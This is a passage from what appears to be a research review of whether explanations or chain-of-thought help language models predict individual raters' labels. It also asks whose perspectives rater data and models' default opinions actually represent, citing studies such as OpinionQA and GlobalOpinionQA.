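The test slightly disadvantaged the prompts with reasoning, however, because they had 15 examples and those without had 45. A tie might therefore mean that each example with reasoning helped more. The researchers also ran fewer experiments with reasoning and have less confidence in those results.

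With plain examples, the models tended to do better on raters who disagreed with the majority, but with reasoning in the prompt, the difference had no clear direction. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that methods that don't involve prompting tended to do worse on these raters.

More recent work confirms that it is hard to change how a model already interprets a task. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine chat models to label toxic posts, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and high-confidence errors were especially hard to correct.

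But when Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the models changed their labels to fit it, and their confidence did not drop. So models do respond to stated criteria, though often not enough to fix a mistake. Explanations might therefore still help if they state a rater's criteria plainly, such as "I count any mention of a boss or a police officer as authority."

### Explanations of the item itself

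Explanations have helped more clearly when they are about the item the model must judge. Beiduo Chen and colleagues at LMU Munich have published several studies of this. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, they took 341 inference items, each with written explanations from four experts, and had two chat models predict how 100 other people had labelled the same items.

One prompt contained only the item. A second added the experts' explanations without their labels, and a third included the labels by ending each explanation with a phrase such as "so I choose neutral". The table gives the average gap between the predicted and human distributions, using whichever way of presenting the explanations worked better for each model.

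| Prompt | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Item only | 0.342 | 0.260 |
| With explanations | 0.290 | 0.258 |
| With explanations and labels | 0.232 | 0.245 |

For comparison, giving every label equal probability has a gap of 0.350, and the four experts' own distribution has a gap of 0.296.

Llama gained almost nothing from the explanations until it also had the labels. The labels were probably necessary because the models sometimes misread the explanations, taking phrases such as "do not mention" as support for contradiction when the expert had meant neutral.

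None of the three prompts gave the labels without the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. Four people's labels are good evidence about how 100 people will vote, so averaging them with the model's own prediction might have produced much of the improvement.

Llama also learned more than the gap suggests. Chen and colleagues calculated a distance correlation, which is high when items with very different human distributions also have very different predicted ones. Llama's rose from 0.677 to 0.802 with explanations and labels, and to 0.688 with the four experts' labels alone. The prompt with explanations helped Llama tell items apart even though its average error barely changed.

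A follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people need to write the explanations. Models wrote explanations for the labels the experts had chosen. Another version used no human labels and included one explanation for each of the three possible labels. The table gives the KL divergence from the 100 people's distributions, where lower is better.

| Added to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
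|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.265 | 0.259 |
| Human explanations with labels | 0.187 | 0.238 |
| Model-written explanations for the same labels | 0.192 | 0.234 |
| One model-written explanation per possible label | 0.252 | 0.295 |

Model-written explanations worked as well as human-written ones, as long as human labels determined which answers they supported. Without those labels, most of GPT-4o's improvement disappeared, and Llama did worse than it did with no explanations. The human labels seem to have helped more than the human wording of the explanations.

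The wording did need to fit the item, though. In a test with Llama, the researchers replaced the human explanations with ones written for other items that supported the same label, and the predictions became clearly worse. The text of the explanations therefore affected the predictions, not just the labels. But an explanation about the wrong item may confuse a model, so the decline doesn't measure how much a relevant explanation helps. A comparison with a prompt containing only labels would separate the benefit of relevant explanations from the harm of mismatched ones.

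The explanations did not have to be convincing either. A human reader checked 1,581 model-written explanations for 100 items, and the rejected ones worked about as well as the accepted ones. The KL divergence was 0.237 to 0.239 with rejected explanations and 0.240 to 0.241 with accepted ones.

A third study, *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), connects short explanations to long traces directly. It had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, reason about each item, then extracted the statements for and against each possible answer and gave them to smaller chat models. In one item, Ash passes a test after failing it the first time, and the question is how Ash will feel. In its trace, R1 gives reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" before choosing "accomplished".

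The table shows how closely Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smaller models, matched people's ranking of the answers. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| Text added to the prompt | VariErr NLI | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| Human explanations | 0.741 | 0.405 | 0.451 |
| Supporting statements from R1 | 0.605 | 0.650 | 0.611 |
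| Supporting statements from QwQ | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.638 |

Human explanations were the most helpful text for VariErr NLI, where experts had written several clear reasons for specific labels. They made the rankings worse on the other two datasets, where people had left only a few vague comments. Statements from the reasoning traces helped on all three datasets.

Supporting statements were also more useful than opposing ones, and opposing statements alone usually made the results worse. The researchers suggest that models argue more clearly for an answer than against one. A long trace may therefore be useful because it contains arguments for several answers, while much of its back-and-forth adds little. A single rater's explanation normally supports one answer, so providing a similar range of arguments would take explanations from several raters who disagree.

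The smaller models received only extracts from reasoning traces. When Chen, Hu and colleagues passed complete traces between models, the traces almost entirely determined the top answer. Extracts that leave out the final verdict are less likely to have that effect.

These studies all give the model evidence about the item it has to judge. The DeMeVa prompts contained explanations only for other items, so improvements from same-item explanations don't support the team's analogy.

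### What one rater's explanations reveal

Attached explanations help predict a rater only if that person's reasons follow a pattern. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr NLI by type of reasoning and found large differences between raters. One rater relied on something being absent from the text in 44% of explanations, while another drew on inferences from general knowledge in 30%.

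But a reason doesn't always determine the label. Two raters can both notice that the text doesn't mention something, and one will choose neutral and the other contradiction. A model that has learned what a rater notices still has to learn which label the rater gives in that case. It can learn this from labels and explanations together in a way that it can't from either alone.

It may also take many explanations to reveal a rater's pattern, because a single explanation is mostly about the item. On VariErr NLI, Chen, Hong and colleagues' rater classifier was right just over half the time when given one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 from the same person.

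With 50 labelled and explained examples in the prompt, Qwen3 4B predicted only 53.5% of a rater's labels on VariErr NLI, up from 47.2% with no examples. Fine-tuning it on the rater's full record raised this to 63.8%. Much larger models made better use of the examples, which narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained the model further on pairs of explanations for the same item and label, one by the target rater and one by someone else, to teach it to prefer the target's. Another model, asked which of the four raters an answer most resembled, picked the right one 32.8% of the time, up from 30.0%. Label accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.7%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy stayed at 51.2%.

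So a model can get better at explaining like a particular person without getting better at predicting that person's labels. This is less surprising given that the training pairs had the same label and that raters differ partly in style, such as how long their explanations are and how often they use words like "might". A convincing imitation of a rater's reasoning therefore isn't good evidence that the model will judge as the rater does.

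In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a far larger benefit. Their existing classifier, which took each rater's identity into account, had a macro-F1 of 70.5 on VariErr NLI. Systems that also learned to write the rater's explanations reached 92.3 and 93.9.

This 20-point gain can't be attributed to the explanations. The researchers put the raters' true labels in prompts they used to train the explanation model. They describe replacing these with the classifier's predictions at test time, but that leaves it unclear what improved the labels so much, especially since they kept the classifier fixed while training the better system. Their systems also matched a rater's labels exactly about 92% of the time, on data where raters agree only moderately with each other.

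### Testing the analogy

A short explanation works only partly like a reasoning trace. It can give a model information about a rater's criteria, as a reasoning example can, but it doesn't make the model reason before answering, and it usually covers one answer where a long trace might consider several. The analogy is also less encouraging than the DeMeVa team seem to have hoped. In the experiments by Chochlakis and colleagues, reasoning examples did little for larger models on subjective questions, so explanations that worked in the same way should do little too.

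A direct test would compare four kinds of examples:

- labels only
- labels with the rater's explanations
- labels with shuffled explanations
- labels with long reasoning traces

Each kind would be tested with an instruction to answer immediately and with an instruction to use CoT, which makes eight conditions. If explanations work like traces, both should lower the error by similar amounts compared with labels only, and shuffled explanations should not. If shuffled explanations help just as much, the benefit comes from the format.

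The same eight conditions would show whether explanations or traces increase the benefit of CoT. Suppose CoT lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.23 with labels only, and from 0.24 to 0.20 with explanations. Explanations would then double the benefit of CoT, from 0.02 to 0.04. If explanations lowered the error by the same amount with and without CoT, they would be useful but wouldn't increase the benefit of CoT.

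The immediate and CoT prompts should use identical examples, with the explanation or trace after the label, so that only the final instruction differs. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of reasoning with that of the order of label and text, which made a large difference in Ye and Durrett's experiments. A separate set of prompts could put the explanation or trace before the label to test whether models benefit from imitating it.

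The shuffled explanations should come from the same rater and support the same label but belong to other items, so that they keep the rater's style but no longer match the text. VariErr NLI would also allow a subtler swap, using an explanation from another rater who gave the same item the same label. If that worked as well as the rater's own explanation, the model would be learning about the task and not about the rater.

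Long traces are the hardest part to get right because no dataset discussed here contains raters' full reasoning. A model could expand each explanation into a trace that considers the other labels and ends with the rater's choice, but it might add arguments the rater never had in mind. Asking some raters to think aloud would be slower but more faithful.

Researchers could test all 500 or so items in each dataset, rather than the DeMeVa team's 50, by predicting each item with examples drawn from the rest. This would cut the sampling error by about two-thirds. Repeating each condition with several random sets of examples would show how much the results depend on the choice of examples. Researchers could run all eight conditions on a single recent model, Gemma 4, because it reasons only when prompted to.

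## Whose perspective a closer match represents

A model can only move closer to the perspectives of particular people. Some people made the comparisons of chatbot answers used to train the RLHF model, and others labelled the posts and conversations used to test it. Most of the public did neither, although the phrase "human perspectives" suggests that the model has moved closer to everyone.

### The people who gave the ratings

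The best-documented training raters worked on early models. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, its 2022 model. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They wrote openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". Most of the raters were young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over, according to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

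The same year, Anthropic gave its raters more freedom by letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It also didn't select them for agreement. The raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, as Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*.

The raters who test the models are different people. The LeWiDi-2025 pools vary enormously in size, as the training data show.

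| Dataset | Raters | Average ratings per person |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 4 | 400 |
| VariErrNLI | 4 | 361 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 29 |
| Irony | 506 | 120 |

The annotators of the irony data were balanced by gender and nationality, and the data cover nine languages. By contrast, only four people rated the paraphrases, so a single person accounts for a quarter of the ratings. A prompt printed in Sorensen and Choi's paper describes one of the four as a 26-year-old Chinese man studying for a master's degree. Even if a system predicts these four people's ratings very well, we learn little about how well it would predict anyone else's.

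The claim about CoT relies on the study by Ni and colleagues, which uses labels from three more groups. Native English speakers in India labelled the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, trained student assistants labelled the Gab posts, and contractors in the United States judged the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. So when CoT lowers the gap on GoEmotions, the model has become better at predicting how these Indian raters read Reddit comments. It may also have become better at predicting how other people read them, but the gap doesn't measure that.

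Researchers need to say whose views a survey records, however large the survey is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a benchmark drawn from one national platform can be useful, provided its creators name the population. The World Values Survey covers much of the world, but it grew out of a European project, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns that Western assumptions shaped the survey's questions.

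### Whose views models give by default

The standard test of a model's default views is OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions introduced earlier. Santurkar and colleagues, who created it, put the questions to nine models without naming a perspective, then compared the answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Their measure of closeness is the average, over all questions, of

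1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers and N is the number of options. Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, while the model always answers "a great deal". Half the answers are one step off, so W is 0.5 and the closeness is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

All 60 groups were closer to the US public than any of the models was. The table compares a base model and an RLHF model from that study with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scored on nearly the same questions.

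| Model | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | 0.721 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.717 | 0.660 |

In the OpinionQA study, text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from both liberals and conservatives. Its liberal tilt came from a larger drop in its match with conservatives, though people often summarise the result as RLHF making models more liberal. It typically gave one answer a probability above 0.99, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates, which they describe as almost a caricature of those groups.

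Some of the drop may come from the method, since all three rows rely on first-token probabilities, which often misrepresent what chat models have learned about people. The models also differ in ways other than RLHF. Although text-davinci-003's views were consistent with the demographics of InstructGPT's raters, Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI doesn't publish who rates answers for its production systems.

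GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extends the test to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. An Anthropic chatbot's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. To the authors' surprise, the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This weakens the case that RLHF raters caused the tilt toward these countries. The mostly English text used in initial training may matter more.

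Later tests show much the same pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared eight models with the World Values Survey. The models' answers were closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Asking questions in a country's language brought the answers closer to that country's opinion in over 82% of cases. By contrast, Anthropic's 2023 model stayed closer to Western opinion even when questioned in Russian.

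A model can be close to Americans on average but closer to some of them than to others. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested how models react to politicians' social media posts, most models favoured posts by US Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. GPT-5.6 supported 42% of posts from Russia's opposition and 4% of those from its ruling party.

The task matters too. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly balanced on 77 of them, while DeepSeek's were mostly balanced on only 11 and mostly supported the proposition on 38. These figures measure agreement with a proposition as worded, so they don't place either model on the left or the right. But they suggest that a model that picks a side in a multiple-choice survey may avoid doing so in an essay.

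### What reasoning does to a learned slant

None of these tests compares a model's default views with and without reasoning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closer with a controlled experiment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic.

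When the models answered immediately, they exaggerated the partisan lean of their training answers. If 70% of those answers were Democratic, the models gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time on questions the training covered. When they reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the training mixture.

This is probably the best evidence that reasoning can make a model's own answers less one-sided. But the answers moved towards the training data, not the public. A model trained on 90% Democratic answers would still side with Democrats about 90% of the time after reasoning, whatever the public thought. The experiment also trained small models directly on political answers, which shapes their views much more bluntly than training them on which of two replies is more helpful.

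The reward model can also introduce a slant. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructions about whose preferences to apply weren't enough to fix this.

### Common sense and hidden disagreement

The DeMeVa team suspected that RLHF makes models rely on common sense and so miss less obvious disagreement. In their example from the irony data, someone reminisces about when annas and paise, old Indian coins, could pay for a day's living, and someone else replies, "How old are you?" The reply looks like a sincere question, but more than half of the raters called it ironic.

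The evidence for this is thin. Ignatev and colleagues looked through samples of the development data and published one example. They didn't count how often models wrongly predicted unanimity, and they didn't run the same prompts on base models.

Their method could also produce false unanimity by itself, because it counts only the most probable label for each rater. Suppose a model correctly gives each of five raters a 40% chance of calling a reply ironic. The method will count five predictions of "not ironic" and lose the disagreement reflected in those probabilities. Averaging the probabilities would preserve it.

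Base models had trouble with irony too. The pretrained Gemma 3 12B that Sorensen and Choi tested got 33.6% of individual irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. The 27B version got 31.2% wrong, and the RLHF-trained GPT-4o got about 29% wrong in DeMeVa's experiment. These error rates don't measure false unanimity, and the prompts differed, but the results don't suggest that RLHF makes irony harder to recognise.

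A weaker version of the idea has better support, because post-training seems to narrow what models say. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models playing survey participants repeated the same two-word sequences far more than base models did, making their answers 8 to 14 times as similar to each other. It remains a guess whether RLHF is responsible and whether "common sense" describes the result.

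### From a closer match to representation

The step from "CoT improves the match" to "the model represents human perspectives" needs several premises:

1. CoT brings a model's predictions closer to raters' labels.
2. The labels express what the raters think.
3. The raters can stand for people in general.
4. Predicting a perspective is a way of representing it.

CoT also narrowed the gap on random items, so the objection that it only makes models more cautious doesn't refute the claim about predictions. But the gain is small, and on divided items it mostly disappears when the prompt contains rated examples.

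Labels may not express what raters think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. If rater A813's 3 for Steve's "hi" was that kind of answer, a model that predicts it has matched a number that doesn't represent a perspective.

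Defenders of standard practice reply that such noise averages out, or that better statistical models can account for it. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency skews the ratings in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

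This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that consistent raters are right, since a rater who gives every prompt a 100 is perfectly consistent. The study's finding that 57% of the cases it classified involved no real attitude comes from only 44 pairs of ratings, all chosen because they were inconsistent. Most labels may still express a real attitude, especially when the rater has written a reason.

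### What standing the raters have

The objection to treating raters as people in general is that four people, or even 506, are not a sample of humanity. One reply is that raters needn't be a sample, because they can have other jobs. Coyne distinguishes three:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time for.
- **Evidence.** Raters supply information, either about facts or about what a community believes.
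- **Authority.** Raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

What counts as a good match depends on the raters' role. Ni and colleagues criticised DeepSeek-R1 for assuming that all Gab raters would apply the hate speech guideline in the same way. If the raters' job was extension, they were supposed to apply it uniformly, and their disagreements are mostly errors. If they were evidence of how people react to a post, a model should predict their disagreements, and DeepSeek-V3's attention to different backgrounds makes more sense.

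The phrase "human perspectives" seems to imply that raters have the authority to speak for the public, which is the hardest role for them to earn. Coyne argues that raters could have this authority only if they were a random or representative group and the designers had agreed to hand over some control to them. The pools described above weren't set up that way. OpenAI's early practice of favouring applicants who agreed with its researchers would rule it out, since people chosen for agreeing with a company can't speak independently for the public. A closer match to test raters therefore gives a model no democratic legitimacy, however large the improvement.

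### Predicting, answering and covering the range

Even if the raters did speak for the public, a model could predict their views without acting on them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one field of organisational decision-making, models had similar accuracy even though their decision processes differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's values. Their answers alone therefore didn't show which values they were applying. Prediction is sometimes enough, as when a company uses a model to pick out contested posts for human moderators, but the model then represents people only as an opinion poll does.

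For uses that demand more, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three goals: steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism. Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political views that the public considers acceptable.

| Goal | What the model does with Steve's "hi" | Relevant evidence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
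| Overton | Explains both the sincere and the mocking reading | Whether its text covers the reasonable readings | False balance |
| Steerable | Gives a 3 when answering as rater A813 | Predictions for named people or groups | Stereotypes |
| Distributional | Answers 1 half the time, and 2 or 3 otherwise | Repeated answers compared with a population's | No settled view, and harmful opinions at their natural rate |

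The percentages in Ni and colleagues' study don't fully test any of these. They come closest to distributional pluralism, but a model that writes "50% of raters will say 1" may still answer 1 every time someone asks. Matching the distribution is also not always what people want. A chatbot that told half its users that "hi" was sincere and the other half that it wasn't would match the raters, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what Steve's friend meant. Matching the majority avoids this problem but leaves out half of the raters in this example, and if a minority consistently reads things differently, it leaves out the same people every time.

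Steering a model toward a group may restore a minority's views, but it can also produce a caricature of the group. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, compared with 42.1% of Russians. By default, the model had given "morally unacceptable" only 0.8%, so the prompt replaced a large underestimate with a large overestimate.

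Newer models still misrepresent the differences between demographic groups when they role-play. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Protestants to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70% of it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, six models playing survey respondents got the direction of demographic differences right in only 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons, so they can't be relied on even to tell which group favours something more.

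Asking for estimates works better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of about four in five group differences right, counting predictions of no difference as half right. Still, a demographic group may be the wrong unit. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that clusters of raters with similar values predicted people's judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. Accuracy can also vary with the views being predicted. It varied across the political spectrum for the models that Berdoz and colleagues trained on individuals' answers, and they warn that using such models too early could disenfranchise some political viewpoints.

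CoT may help most with Overton pluralism, because written reasoning can show the user several readings. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models that Kamath and colleagues tested often did this. But neither study checked whether the traces covered all the readings that people find reasonable. To check, researchers would need to list those readings and decide whose judgment of "reasonable" to use.
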